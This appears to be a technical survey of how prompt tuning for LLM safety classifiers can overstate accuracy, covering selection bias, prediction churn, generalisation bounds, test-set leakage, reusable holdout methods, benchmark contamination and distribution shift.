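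With seven alternatives, however, there were seven chances of a lucky result. The *Bonferroni correction* multiplies the p-value by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.11. On a second set of 120 examples, the same rewrite gained 5 points, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.031. That makes luck a less likely explanation, but accuracy varied by about 3.3 points when Ji reran the original panel. Ji describes the gain as exploratory.

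The original panel had abstained on all seven fixed examples, and abstaining counted as a mistake. The rewrite told the sceptic to answer "not grounded" instead of abstaining when support was missing. A safety classifier could similarly gain accuracy by giving a verdict on cases it used to send to human review, which the team might not want.

Ji's development set had only 24 examples, too few to separate good rewrites from bad ones. Two rewrites each got 16 of the 24 right, one more than the original prompt. On the 120 held-out examples, one scored 59.2% and the other 50.8%, which was below the original's score. The standard error of a score on 24 examples is almost 10 points, so a tie between these two rewrites is unsurprising.

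### Validation and test gains in 17 runs

In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) compared how much tuning improved validation scores with how much it improved test scores. GPT-5 rewrote prompts for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini in up to three rounds. The tasks were deciding whether evidence was hearsay under US law, following detailed instructions about the form of an answer, solving competition mathematics problems, removing personal information from requests, and answering exam questions in six subjects. The hearsay task resembles content moderation, which was not tested, because the model applies a written rule to give a yes-or-no verdict.

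Of 19 runs, 17 ended with an edited prompt. In those 17, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation sets and 5.2 points on the test sets, so about 66% of the gain carried over. The paper's discussion gives 61%, but its tables support 66%. Validation accuracy rose in 12 runs, and in three of those, the edited prompt classified one fewer test item correctly.

The largest gap was on hearsay with GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-5 replaced a one-sentence task description with a six-step procedure, and validation accuracy rose from 76% to 96%. Test accuracy rose from 71% to 73%, or from 35 to 36 correct answers out of 49.

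These averages are uncertain. Mitra and Mahmud used a single random seed, and each run had 14 to 32 validation items and 30 to 66 test items. The two average gains differ by 2.7 points, but the runs vary so much that the standard error of this difference is about 2 points. The true difference could plausibly be zero, or more than twice the measured one.

Besides selection bias, the gap between validation and test gains could come from GPT-5 writing rules to suit the validation items, because from the second round it saw the ones whose outcomes had changed. In eight of the 17 runs, the program returned the prompt from the last round instead of the one with the highest validation score. The average gains in those eight were 7.8 points on validation and 3.4 on test, compared with 8.0 and 6.7 in the nine runs that selected by validation score. The two groups used almost entirely different models,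 so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that selection caused most of the gap. GPT-5 did not see the test items in any of these runs. When Mitra and Mahmud supplied them in a separate experiment, the test gain was much larger.

### Small net changes can hide large churn

An edit that gets one more item right overall may have fixed one mistake and changed nothing else, or it may have fixed seven and introduced six. *Churn* is the number of items whose verdicts change between right and wrong, so it is 1 in the first case and 13 in the second. The table gives the test results that Mitra and Mahmud reported for the original and final prompts. The p-values come from an exact McNemar test on their counts.

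| Task | Model | Test items | Fixed | Broken | Net change | Churn | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay | GPT-4o mini | 49 | 8 | 9 | −1 | 17 | 1.00 |
| Hearsay | GPT-4.1 mini | 49 | 7 | 6 | +1 | 13 | 1.00 |
| Instructions | GPT-4o mini | 42 | 6 | 4 | +2 | 10 | 0.75 |
| Instructions | GPT-4.1 mini | 42 | 12 | 2 | +10 | 14 | 0.01 |
| Personal information | GPT-4o mini | 38 | 7 | 3 | +4 | 10 | 0.34 |
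| Personal information | GPT-4.1 mini | 38 | 10 | 0 | +10 | 10 | 0.002 |
| Mathematics | GPT-4.1 mini | 30 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 7 | 1.00 |
| Exams, six subjects | GPT-4o mini | 393 | 31 | 23 | +8 | 54 | 0.34 |
| Exams, six subjects | GPT-4.1 mini | 393 | 17 | 8 | +9 | 25 | 0.11 |

In five of the nine rows, churn is at least five times the net change. Only the two rows with a gain of ten items each have a p-value below 0.05, and only the one on personal information remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for nine comparisons.

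On hearsay with GPT-4o mini, the two prompts differed on 17 of 49 items. Two prompts with the same accuracies but unrelated mistakes would differ on about 20. If the candidates in such a search differ this much, scoring them on the same items does little to reduce selection bias. With GPT-4.1 mini on the exams, the prompts differed on 25 of 393 items, whereas prompts with unrelated mistakes would differ on about 115, so scoring them on the same items would reduce the bias considerably.

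Some churn occurs even when the prompt doesn't change. When Mitra and Mahmud reran an unchanged prompt on 42 test items from the instructions task, one outcome changed. A team can run its old prompt twice to see how much churn to expect without an edit.

Broken items matter in moderation because users and moderators may rely on verdicts that used to be right. Mitra and Mahmud cite a 2024 study of toxicity detection in which updates to commercial language models broke 10.9% of individual predictions. In 87.9% of the cases where overall accuracy improved, some correct predictions became wrong. Those changes came from new model versions rather than edited prompts, but an overall score can hide either kind.

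Low churn doesn't necessarily mean a prompt is better. In a small experiment on the hearsay task, Mitra and Mahmud told the optimiser model which items its previous edit had fixed and broken. This reduced average churn on the optimisation set from 5.2 items per round to 3.1, but test accuracy fell by more than 5 points with or without this information.

### When a biased score still picks a good prompt

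A winner's score can be too high even if the winner is the best candidate. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* that this was generally true of their method, OPRO. OPRO shows the optimiser model the earlier prompts, their scores and a few examples of the task, and normally generates eight new prompts per step. On a set of school mathematics problems, it found the instruction "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step," with which one of Google's PaLM 2 models scored 80.2%, compared with 71.8% for "Let's think step by step." The models are long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

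OPRO normally chooses prompts by their scores on the optimisation set, without a validation set. Yang and colleagues found that these scores were often 5% to 20% higher than the test scores. Luck alone could produce gaps of this size. Some of their tasks had 50 examples in the optimisation set, and one experiment ran for 200 steps, enough to generate 1,600 prompts. The best of 1,600 independent prompts with a true accuracy of 80% would score about 96% on 50 examples. OPRO's prompts were not independent, which would reduce the effect of luck, but overfitting to the examples may have widened the gap.

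Yang and colleagues reply that overfitting does little harm if it raises all the scores by a similar amount, because the best prompt still scores highest. When they added a validation set in two experiments, accuracy on it rose and fell with accuracy on the optimisation set. This is good evidence that the search was finding better prompts, but weaker evidence that the highest-scoring prompt was the best one, because the accuracy curves are averages over three runs and don't show whether that prompt was better than its closest rivals.

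*Learning from Contrastive Prompts* (Li, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that its method does not really overfit. The method generates ten candidate prompts from explanations of the model's mistakes, then shows the optimiser model the three best and three worst so that it can identify what makes a prompt effective. On two reasoning tasks, accuracy on the optimisation set was similar to or lower than accuracy on the validation set. But this comparison covers prompts from the whole search, and selection bias affects the one with the highest score. That prompt's score could still be too high even if prompts scored equally well on both sets on average.

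The prompts' rankings on the two sets had a correlation of between 0.45 and 0.55, where 1 would mean an identical order. The optimisation scores were therefore only a rough guide to which prompts were better, but choosing by them still seems to have helped. Li and colleagues reported test accuracy on 17 reasoning tasks for both the last prompt in the search and the one with the highest optimisation score. The highest-scoring prompt did better on nine tasks and worse on eight, but its accuracy was about 2.6 points higher on average.

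*Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, 2026) reports almost no gap between the notes used for tuning and new notes. Murin used three differently worded prompts to extract the same facts from hospital discharge notes with GPT-5.4 nano. One prompt often disagreed with the other two, so a larger model rewrote it in two rounds, using a set of 150 notes. This reduced the number of targeted disagreements from 547 to 75. The median kappa between the three prompts was 0.70 both on these notes and on another 150 that Murin used only once, after the prompts were final. On three larger samples, it was between 0.65 and 0.67.

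Murin had no human labels, so these figures measure agreement between the prompts, not accuracy. The procedure also left little room for selection bias. The program accepted any rewrite that kept the required output format, without choosing the highest scorer from a large group, and it stopped after two rounds. With so little choice, the calculation for the 20 equal prompts would predict a small gap.

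### What a generalisation bound says

A *generalisation bound* is a mathematical limit on how far a prompt's true error rate can exceed its measured one. It might say, for example, that with 90% probability the true error rate is at most 30%, even though the team chose the prompt for its score on the same items. One standard form is

true error ≤ measured error + √((ln(1/P) + ln(n/δ)) / 2n)

Here n is the number of labelled items and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. P is a weight between 0 and 1 that the team gives to the prompt before looking at the items. The weights of all possible prompts must add up to 1, so the team cannot give every prompt a high weight.

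Each of the 20 equal prompts could have a weight of 1/20. With 100 items and δ = 10%, the square root is about 0.22. If the winner has a measured accuracy of 87.5%, and so a measured error of 12.5%, the bound on its true error is about 35%. The true error is 20%, so the bound is correct but loose. With 1,000 items, the square root falls to about 0.08.

An optimiser model can write prompts that nobody listed in advance. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) follows earlier work in weighting each prompt by the probability that a language model would generate it. A short, ordinary question gets a relatively high weight, while a long list of unusual exceptions gets a very low one and therefore a looser bound. There are far more possible long lists than short questions, so it is easier to find a long list that fits the labelled items by chance.

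Earlier bounds of this type were useful only with a lot of data. Madras and colleagues tightened them by first giving the language model some text about the task, which makes relevant prompts more probable. They tested this on hate speech classification, using Gemini 2.0 Flash and ProTeGi's search method. The table compares three prompts whose weights came from the same introductory text.

| Prompt | Error on the optimisation set | Test error | Bound on the error |
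|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten: "Does this input contain hate speech?" | 17.5% | 14.5% | 149.7% |
| Tuned for accuracy: a 30-word question with a definition | 8.7% | 14.1% | 163% |
| Tuned for a low bound: "Is this hate speech?" | 13.1% | 11.2% | 46.8% |

The prompt tuned for accuracy had the lowest error on the optimisation set, but its test error was more than 5 points higher. The shorter question had a lower test error. This suggests that penalising improbable prompts can reduce overfitting, though the result comes from a single data set. The bounds are harder to compare because the search tested prompts on different numbers of items.

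The first two bounds are *vacuous* because they are above 100% and so rule nothing out. The third, 46.8%, is not vacuous, but it is far above the test error of 11.2%. If fewer than 46.8% of the comments were hateful, a classifier that flagged nothing would have an error rate below this bound. A bound is useful only if it is below the error rate of such a trivial classifier. This requires a low measured error, many labelled items and a prompt with a fairly high weight.

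Most policy prompts are much longer than these questions. Suppose a policy has 500 tokens and the language model gives each token a probability of about one in seven. The team would need about 200,000 labelled items to bring the square root down to 5 percentage points. It could reduce that number by giving the language model the old policy first, so that only the changes were improbable.

A separate test set gives a much tighter bound. If the team settles on the prompt before using the test set, the bound is the measured error plus √(ln(1/δ) / 2n). With 160 test items and δ = 10%, the added term is about 8.5 percentage points, regardless of the prompt's length or how many others the team tried. Both kinds of bound assume that new items come from the same source as the labelled ones, so neither covers a change in the kind of content users post.

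## How test examples influence a prompt that should not have seen them

The error bound for a separate test set holds only if the test items had no influence on the prompt. *Leakage* is any route by which information about the test items reaches the prompt. A clean test set reveals when selection bias has inflated a validation score, but leakage inflates the test score itself, and the team may have no other data that would reveal the problem.

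### Test items copied into the prompt

Test examples influence a prompt most directly when they appear in it with their correct verdicts. This can happen by accident. The person choosing examples for a policy prompt may remember a striking conversation but forget that it is in the test set. An optimiser model may also copy test examples into the prompt if a programming mistake gives it the test file.

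A conversation with the names changed is still the same example. Mitra and Mahmud told their optimiser model not to reuse the scenario of any item it had seen, even with different people, and to prefer abstract rules to examples. They also searched their 19 final prompts for runs of eight words that appeared in the data. Sixteen prompts had none, and the other three shared only a stock phrase from mathematics or a pattern of true-or-false answers.

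This search is quick to run, but it finds only verbatim copying. If a test message reads "My ex keeps texting me that he will burn my car tonight", and the prompt gives the example of a woman whose former partner threatens to set fire to her vehicle, the search misses the match because the two share no run of eight words. The best prevention is to store the test set where neither the policy writer nor the optimiser program can open it, and to use the search as a second check.

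### Related items in different sets

Suppose a team has 600 labelled conversations, three from each of 200 users, and divides them at random into three equal sets. For about 56% of the test conversations, the optimisation set will contain another conversation by the same user. If a user insults everyone with the same unusual phrase, a rule written for one of those conversations will also catch the others. The team could then conclude from the test score that the rule works on new content, when it may work only on that user.

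To prevent this, the team should group related conversations and assign each whole group to one set. A group might be everything one user wrote, a discussion thread, or all the copies of a chain message. Different users can also post nearly the same text, so the team should search for similar items across the sets before tuning.

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) faced this problem in *HALLMARK*, a benchmark for programs that detect false references in scientific papers. They made most of the false references by altering real ones. No false reference in either of the two main public sets is based on a paper that appears as a genuine reference in the other. But 109 of the 244 false references in the hidden test set, and 68 of the 121 in the stress test, are altered versions of genuine references in the public data. A tool tuned on the public data could recognise the original and notice the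 change.

### Reading the test errors

Test items can influence a prompt that contains none of them if the team reads the test errors and adds sentences to the prompt to fix them. According to Mitra and Mahmud, this happened in *Trace2Policy*, another 2026 project, where a person revising the instructions for a legal task read errors from the held-out set in the first round.

A small experiment by Mitra and Mahmud shows how large the effect can be. It used their hearsay task, with 30 training items and 64 test items. GPT-5 rewrote the prompt in two rounds, using an earlier version of their optimiser. The original prompt classified 44 of the test items correctly.

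| What GPT-5 received | Correct test items | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No test items | 47 of 64 | 73.4% |
| The test items as feedback | 61 of 64 | 95.3% |

Tuning raised the score by three items without access to the test set and by 17 with access. This was a single run, and it doesn't show how the prompt tuned with access would perform on new evidence. That prompt could even be the better of the two, because GPT-5 had more examples to learn from, but neither its score nor a confidence interval around it can show whether it is.

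The simplest way to prevent this is to have someone outside the tuning work keep the test set and return only the overall results. The team will eventually want to read the errors, since they may show a gap in the policy. After that, it should move those items into the optimisation set and label a new test set.

### Scores alone can leak

Even if nobody reads the errors, each score gives away a little information about the labels. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrated this with a construction that involves no learning about the task. They were writing about machine-learning competitions, in which entrants submit verdicts on items whose labels are secret and receive a score for each submission. Applied to a test set of 200 conversations, the construction works like this:

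1. Toss a coin for each conversation to produce a list of 200 random verdicts, and repeat this to make 100 lists.
2. Submit every list and record its accuracy.
3. Discard the lists that score below 50%.
4. For each conversation, take the majority verdict of the remaining lists.

About 53 lists remain, with an average accuracy of 52.7%, so each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any given conversation. A majority vote combines these small advantages into a larger one, and the final list scores about 65%. If the lists had also covered conversations that did not count towards the score, the majority vote would be right on only half of those.

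The inflation is much larger than the selection bias from keeping the best random list. The table gives the expected accuracy on the 200 scored conversations.

| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59% | 65% |
| 400 | 60% | 78% |
| 1,600 | 62% | 94% |

Blum and Hardt proved that taking the majority vote of k lists inflates the score on n items by an amount proportional to √(k/n). They simulated a competition with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the published score. As the number of submissions increased, the published score became strongly inflated, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%. Rounding the scores is a weak defence, because the proof still applies when the rounding error is as large as 1/√n, or about 1.6 percentage points with 4,000 labels.

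A team tuning a policy prompt could follow steps similar to the coin tossing without meaning to. It might try 100 small additions to the prompt, most of which do nothing useful, and keep the ones that did not lower the test score. If it puts all of those into the final prompt, it combines many small effects of luck. The test score would probably be inflated less than in the table, because sentences in a prompt do not combine as neatly as votes, and one sentence can't set 200 verdicts independently.

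The standard way to keep test examples from influencing the prompt is to use the test set only once. *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (2026), which used GEPA on a legal classification task, held out 60% of its data as a test set and used it only for the final results.

### Reusing a test set safely

A team that revises its policy every month may not be able to build a new test set each time. Two methods from 2015 allow some reuse of a test set by restricting what the team learns from each score.

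The *reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, *The Reusable Holdout*, 2015) puts a program between the team and the test set. The team submits a prompt, and the program compares the prompt's scores on the optimisation set and the test set. If the two are close, the program returns the optimisation score, so the team learns only that the prompt has not badly overfitted. If they differ by more than a threshold, the program returns the test score with a little random noise added.

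If the threshold is 3 percentage points, the program returns 88% for a prompt that scores 88% on the optimisation set and 87% on the test set. For a prompt that scores 96% and 87%, it returns a figure close to the test score, such as 86.4%. Each answer of this second kind uses up part of a fixed budget, and the program stops answering when the budget runs out. It also adds noise to the threshold, so that the team can't work out the exact test score by submitting prompts whose score gaps fall just above and below the threshold.

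The noise provides a guarantee called *differential privacy*, which limits how much any single test item can affect the answers. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives the limit as

ε = 2B / (σn)

where B is the budget, σ is the size of the noise and n is the number of test items. Replacing one test item can change the probability of any set of answers by a factor of at most e^ε. With a budget of 10, noise of one percentage point and 20,000 items, ε is 0.1 and the factor is about 1.1, so no item matters much. With 200 items, ε is 10 and the factor is about 22,000, which guarantees almost nothing. The method might still help in practice, but its mathematical protection is out of reach for most teams that label their own data.

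Protection is limited even with a large test set. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of questions an analyst can answer reliably with a data set of n items grows exponentially with n if the analyst chooses all the questions in advance. If each question can depend on earlier answers, the number grows only in proportion to n, or to n² with the reusable holdout. A team can therefore reliably test far more prompts if it lists them all before scoring any than if it writes each one in response to the last score.

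The *Ladder*, Blum and Hardt's own method, is simpler. It publishes a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. In the coin-tossing example, most lists would reveal almost nothing, because few would set a new record and each record makes the next one less likely.

A version of the Ladder sets the margin automatically from how much the two sets of verdicts differ. If a new prompt changes whether 10 of 200 verdicts are correct, the margin is about √10, or 3.2 items. Fixing six mistakes and introducing four is a net gain of two items, which is below the margin, so the Ladder would repeat the old score. It would publish the new score if the prompt fixed seven and introduced three, for a net gain of four. This margin corresponds roughly to a significance level of 0.15, which is lenient for deciding whether a prompt is better.

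Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's error grows at most in proportion to (log k / n)^(1/3), compared with √(k/n) for ordinary scoring. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the second quantity by 10 but the first by only about 1.3. They also rescored a real competition with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the original scoring, with no statistically significant differences. This shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest rankings, but it can't show that the Ladder prevents overfitting, because little overfitting had occurred in that competition.

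A disadvantage of using the Ladder for prompt tuning is that when a new prompt is much worse than the old one, the team just sees the old score again. The Ladder also protects only a single sequence of submissions. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Five colleagues who test their prompts separately and then share the results would have the same effect as one participant with five accounts, so they should submit through one account.

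### What happened to heavily reused benchmarks

If repeated scoring were as harmful in practice as in the coin-tossing example, the most popular benchmarks should have become useless. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether this had happened to two sets of labelled images that had been in use for almost a decade. They built new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran a wide range of existing models on them.

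Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set. But the models ranked in almost exactly the same order as before, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test sets, the later gains should have shrunk on new images. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to slightly harder images rather than to reuse of the old test sets.

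This is strong evidence that repeated scoring doesn't necessarily ruin a benchmark. Blum and Hardt suggest this may be because researchers are in effect following the Ladder if they use the test set only to check whether their latest model scores well above the previous best.

The result is less reassuring for a team with 200 test conversations. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images and the usual ImageNet set has 50,000. For the same number of submissions, the √(k/n) formula gives about seven times as much inflation with 200 items as with 10,000. The image models also differed considerably in accuracy, whereas two wordings of a policy may differ by only a point or two, so a little overfitting could reverse their order. A safety team also needs to know how many harmless messages it will block, and a score that is 10 points too high would mislead the team about this even if the best prompt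 still ranked first.

### Benchmarks in the model's training data

Even if a team follows all these precautions, the classifier's underlying model may already have been trained on the test set. Language models learn from internet text, which may include public benchmarks and their labels. This is called *benchmark contamination*, and it may lead the model to reproduce a memorized label instead of applying the policy.

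Contamination can raise the scores of both the old and new prompts, so it may distort the comparison between them less than it distorts the scores. But it could also favour one wording. For example, a prompt that uses the benchmark's category names might make the model more likely to recall the benchmark's labels.

Kim and colleagues found it hard to tell whether a model was judging references well or remembering them from training. They tested models on references from 2024 and 2025, many too recent for the older models to have seen in training. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of the genuine references in the main public set, which come mostly from 2021 to 2023, and 75.9% of the newer ones. The rate hardly changed for two Anthropic models with more recent training data, which may have been better at judging unfamiliar references or may have already seen the newer papers. A test of whether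 Claude Opus 4.7 could name a paper's authors from its title suggested better judgement, but Kim and colleagues consider the evidence preliminary.

They also placed unique marker words in their data. If a model later reproduces one, it has probably trained on the benchmark, but failing to reproduce one doesn't rule this out. For a safety classifier, a better way to prevent the problem is to collect test conversations from after the model's training data ends and never publish them. A team that has to use a public set can compare the results with those on a small private set of similar difficulty.

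### A citation checker with 831 unseen entries

Two studies from 2026 are examples of tuning with these precautions. Neither tested a safety classifier, but Kim and colleagues' citation checker is fairly similar to one, because it sorts items into two classes and its errors can lead to false accusations.

The classifier labels each entry from a reference list as valid or "hallucinated", which covers both invented works and real works with errors such as the wrong venue. Kim and colleagues used GEPA to tune the prompt of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, starting from the default prompt they had used for the other models. GEPA optimised balanced accuracy on 200 entries from the development set, with "uncertain" answers counted as wrong. The optimiser model could describe patterns in the errors but was not allowed to copy authors' names, titles, citation keys or statistics about the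 data. Kim and colleagues then scored the original and tuned prompts on 831 entries that the optimiser had not seen.

| Prompt | Balanced accuracy, 200 development entries | Balanced accuracy, 831 test entries | Test recall | Test false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.0% | 70.2% | 87.1% | 46.8% |
| Tuned | 80.0% | 76.1% | 74.6% | 22.4% |

Tuning raised balanced accuracy by 10 points on the development entries and by about 6 on the test entries. With 200 entries, balanced accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points, so selection bias and chance could explain the difference. The original prompt scored almost the same on both sets, which suggests that they were about equally difficult.

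The tuned prompt is better on the chosen score, but it misses about twice as many false references as the original (25% compared with 13%). In return, it wrongly flags fewer than half as many genuine ones. That trade-off may suit a conference that has to review every flag by hand.

The two sets share no base papers, but Kim and colleagues altered the references in both in the same ways, which can leave traces. They built a simple classifier that used only surface features, such as the length of the text and the number of authors. Among test entries with one of the four types of error that misdescribe a real work, it caught 38.8%, with a false-positive rate of 9.6%. A moderation team that generates its harmful examples with one language model could have the same problem, because tuning might fit the prompt to that model's writing style. Reserving some examples from a different source for the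 test set would help reveal this.

### A research agent tested on new topics

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) tuned a system that searches a collection of documents and writes reports with citations. One model plans the report and another does the research. GEPA rewrote the prompts of both. Language models scored each report from 0 to 1. A wrong answer scored zero, and a correct one earned credit for citations that led to a real page, were relevant and supported the claim.

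Questions about the same article may have related answers, so the researchers kept each article's questions together when they divided the data. They assigned 24 tasks on 12 topics to the training set, 24 tasks on 12 other topics to the validation set, and 500 tasks on a further 254 topics to the test set. They ran the whole procedure three times with different random seeds.

| Run | Validation gain, 24 tasks | Test gain, 500 tasks |
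|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 |

In the first run, the test score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.107). A team that reported only the validation result would have claimed a gain more than two and a half times as large. The tuned prompts did worse than the originals on 147 of the 500 tasks.

Lumer and colleagues read the winning prompts from this run and found that nearly half the text was training questions copied out with their answers and sources. They attribute the inflated validation score to selection bias from choosing the best candidate on only 24 tasks with a noisy scoring method. The copied answers could hardly have raised that score, since the validation set had no topics in common with the training set.

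They also tested whether the answer key helped on the 24 training questions. The score rose by 0.090, about the same as on new topics, and the share of correct answers stayed at 92%. They conclude that the key did not help, but this test was too small to settle the question. Judging by the variation across the 500 test tasks, the true gain on the training questions could plausibly be between −0.04 and 0.22. The original prompts had also answered all but about two of the 24 questions correctly, so the key could have corrected only about two more.

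An answer key could be more useful to a safety classifier, because users often repost the same messages and a copied verdict would be right again unless the policy had changed. Lumer and colleagues suggest telling the optimiser not to write specific answers into the prompt, or lowering a candidate's score when it shares too much text with the training questions. They tried neither, but they did delete the answer key by hand and rescore the remaining rules on 100 test tasks. The shorter prompts kept 0.047 of a total gain of 0.083, and the remaining difference was within the range of chance.

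## When real traffic differs from the labelled data

A team can keep its test set secret, use it only once and still misjudge how well its prompt will work in use. The test score estimates accuracy on new items from the same source as the test items. If all the labelled conversations came from one gaming forum in the spring, the score predicts accuracy on that forum in the spring. A difference between the labelled data and the content the classifier processes in use is called a *distribution shift*.

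### What a test set from the same source leaves out

Harmful messages come in several kinds, and a prompt's overall recall is a weighted average over them:

recall = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Here r₁ is the recall on one kind of message, w₁ is the share of harmful messages that are of that kind, and the other terms are the same quantities for the other kinds. Suppose 70% of the harmful messages in the labelled data are direct insults and 30% are open threats, and the prompt catches 90% of the insults and 80% of the threats. Its recall is 87%. A few months later, half of the harmful messages on the service are insults in a new slang, and the prompt catches only 30% of those. If the other half has the same mix of insults and threats as the labelled data, and the prompt still catches them at the same rates, overall recall has fallen to about 59%.

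The test set contains no slang insults, so the prompt would score 87% whether it caught all of them or none. Labelling ten times as many conversations from the old source would only make the 87% estimate more precise. When a team randomly splits one collection into optimisation, validation and test sets, all three have the same gaps.

Tuning can make the problem worse. If the labelled data comes from a gaming forum, where "I'm going to kill you tonight" usually refers to a match, an optimiser model might add the rule "Do not flag threats to kill unless they mention a real place or weapon". If the labels are correct, this rule would improve the scores on all three sets, but it would let real threats through on a messaging service for schools.

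### Four ways the content or the classifier can change

| Change | What is different | Would the old test set show it? |
|---|---|---|
| New topics or languages | The kinds of harmful and harmless items | No |
| Different prevalence | The share of items that are harmful | No, but the team can recalculate precision |
| People adapt their wording | The harmful items, in response to the classifier | No |
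| New version of the model | The verdicts on the same items | Yes |

New topics and languages bring in content that neither the policy's writer nor the annotators had in mind, and this can greatly increase a classifier's errors. For example, Qwen3Guard misses much more hate in Hindi than in English, which an English test set would not have shown.

A change in prevalence is the easiest difference to handle, because the formula for precision already includes it. But using the formula this way assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, and they often won't. Harm rarely increases evenly across all categories. If prevalence doubles because a group of users has started posting one kind of threat, the mix of harmful messages has changed too, so recall may change.

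The classifier can itself cause traffic to change. Users whose messages it blocks have a reason to look for wording it misses, so recall can fall even if the prompt was excellent when the team introduced it. A new version of the underlying model can also change verdicts, even when the prompt and the messages stay the same.

### Prompts that fill up with narrow rules

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, study prompts that fit the source of their optimisation data too closely. They define a gap between two losses, where loss is a measure of error such as the share of wrong answers:

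gap = loss on the new source − loss on the optimisation set

*Prompt distributional overfitting* occurs when tuning lowers the loss on the optimisation set but widens this gap. This can happen even when the prompt improves on new content. For example, if tuning reduces the error rate from 20% to 10% on the optimisation set and from 30% to 25% on a new source, the gap grows from 10 to 15 percentage points. A team should therefore look at the error rate on the new source as well as the gap.

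Fu and colleagues attribute the problem to long prompts made up of narrow rules, and describe it with this formula:

inefficiency = number of tokens × (1 − average scope)

A rule's scope is how relevant it is to the inputs on average, from 0 to 1. In a counting task, "List each item one by one" is useful almost every time, while "When the input mentions tomatoes, count them as vegetables" is rarely useful. A 400-token prompt with an average scope of 0.25 has an inefficiency of 400 × (1 − 0.25) = 300, and a 150-token prompt with an average scope of 0.6 has an inefficiency of 150 × (1 − 0.6) = 60. Scope is hard to measure, so the method never calculates inefficiency and instead checks for signs that an edit has made the prompt longer or its rules narrower.

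TextReg is a form of *regularisation*, which means discouraging solutions that are more complicated than they need to be. Like ProTeGi, it rewrites prompts using a language model's criticisms, but it adds two checks:

1. *Filter the criticisms.* A language model sorts each proposed correction into a general rule, a patch for one case or a change of style, and keeps only the general rules. It also consults a list of the rules it accepted earlier, and gives more credit to a correction that keeps coming up.
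2. *Check the edit.* After each rewrite, TextReg compares the new prompt with the previous one. If the text has grown by more than 20%, it asks for something shorter. If a language model judges that the rules have become narrower, it asks for broader ones.
3. *Rewrite.* The optimiser model makes the correction that the mistakes call for, and follows the requests for brevity and breadth only as far as the correction allows.

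The researchers tuned prompts on two kinds of puzzle with three objects, then tested the prompts on harder versions with five and seven objects. One kind involves working out the order of objects from clues, and the other involves tracking objects as people swap them. During tuning, a small Qwen model ran the prompts and GPT-4o rewrote them. The final test used four other small models, and the table gives their average accuracy. TextGrad is an optimiser that also uses written criticisms, but without the checks. The untuned prompt includes an instruction to reason step by step.

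| Test puzzles | Untuned | TextGrad | TextGrad with more calls | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering, 5 objects | 55.2% | 49.8% | 54.9% | 56.9% |
| Ordering, 7 objects | 49.3% | 46.1% | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Tracking, 5 objects | 56.5% | 59.4% | 63.0% | 68.4% |
| Tracking, 7 objects | 52.0% | 57.7% | 63.6% | 64.1% |

TextGrad raised the Qwen model's accuracy on new three-object ordering puzzles from 91.0% to 92.2%, but on the harder puzzles its prompts did worse than the untuned prompt. TextGrad also beat TextReg on test puzzles from the same source as the tuning data, by 0.7 points on ordering and 3.8 on tracking, yet TextReg did better on all four harder sets. The change of model could explain part of this reversal. But TextReg also led on seven-object tracking when the researchers used the same model for tuning and testing, by 3.2 points with one model and 1.7 with another.

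TextReg beats TextGrad by an average of 7.0 points in the table, but it makes about twice as many calls to the optimiser model. When Fu and colleagues gave TextGrad a similar number of calls, which it used to choose among eight rewrites at each step, the lead fell to 2.3 points, so more than half of the advantage seems to come from the extra searching. On ordering puzzles, TextReg beat the untuned prompt by only about 2 points.

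Over 12 rounds of tuning, TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 to 351 tokens, while accuracy on seven-object puzzles with two of the models fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. TextReg's prompts ended at 160 tokens, with 47.0% accuracy. A third optimiser, REVOLVE, produced shorter prompts than TextReg, at 131 tokens, but reached only 43.9%, so prompt length alone doesn't explain TextReg's higher accuracy.

Fu and colleagues did not test safety classification, and safety policies, unlike puzzles, need some narrow rules. A rule about encouraging eating disorders might be relevant to one message in 10,000, so its scope would be nearly zero and TextReg's filter could discard it as a patch for one case. It makes more sense to judge a narrow rule by whether the policy requires it. The filter looks more useful for removing exceptions that the optimiser model has invented.

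### Testing on a data set that the prompt has never seen

A team with labelled data from several sources can simulate a shift before one happens. In *leave-one-dataset-out testing*, the team sets aside one data set, tunes the prompt on the others, and scores the tuned prompt on the one set aside. It repeats this for every data set and averages the scores, so with five data sets it tunes five prompts. If the team instead pooled the data and divided it at random, every source would be in both the optimisation set and the test set, and the score would be little evidence of how the prompt performs on new sources.

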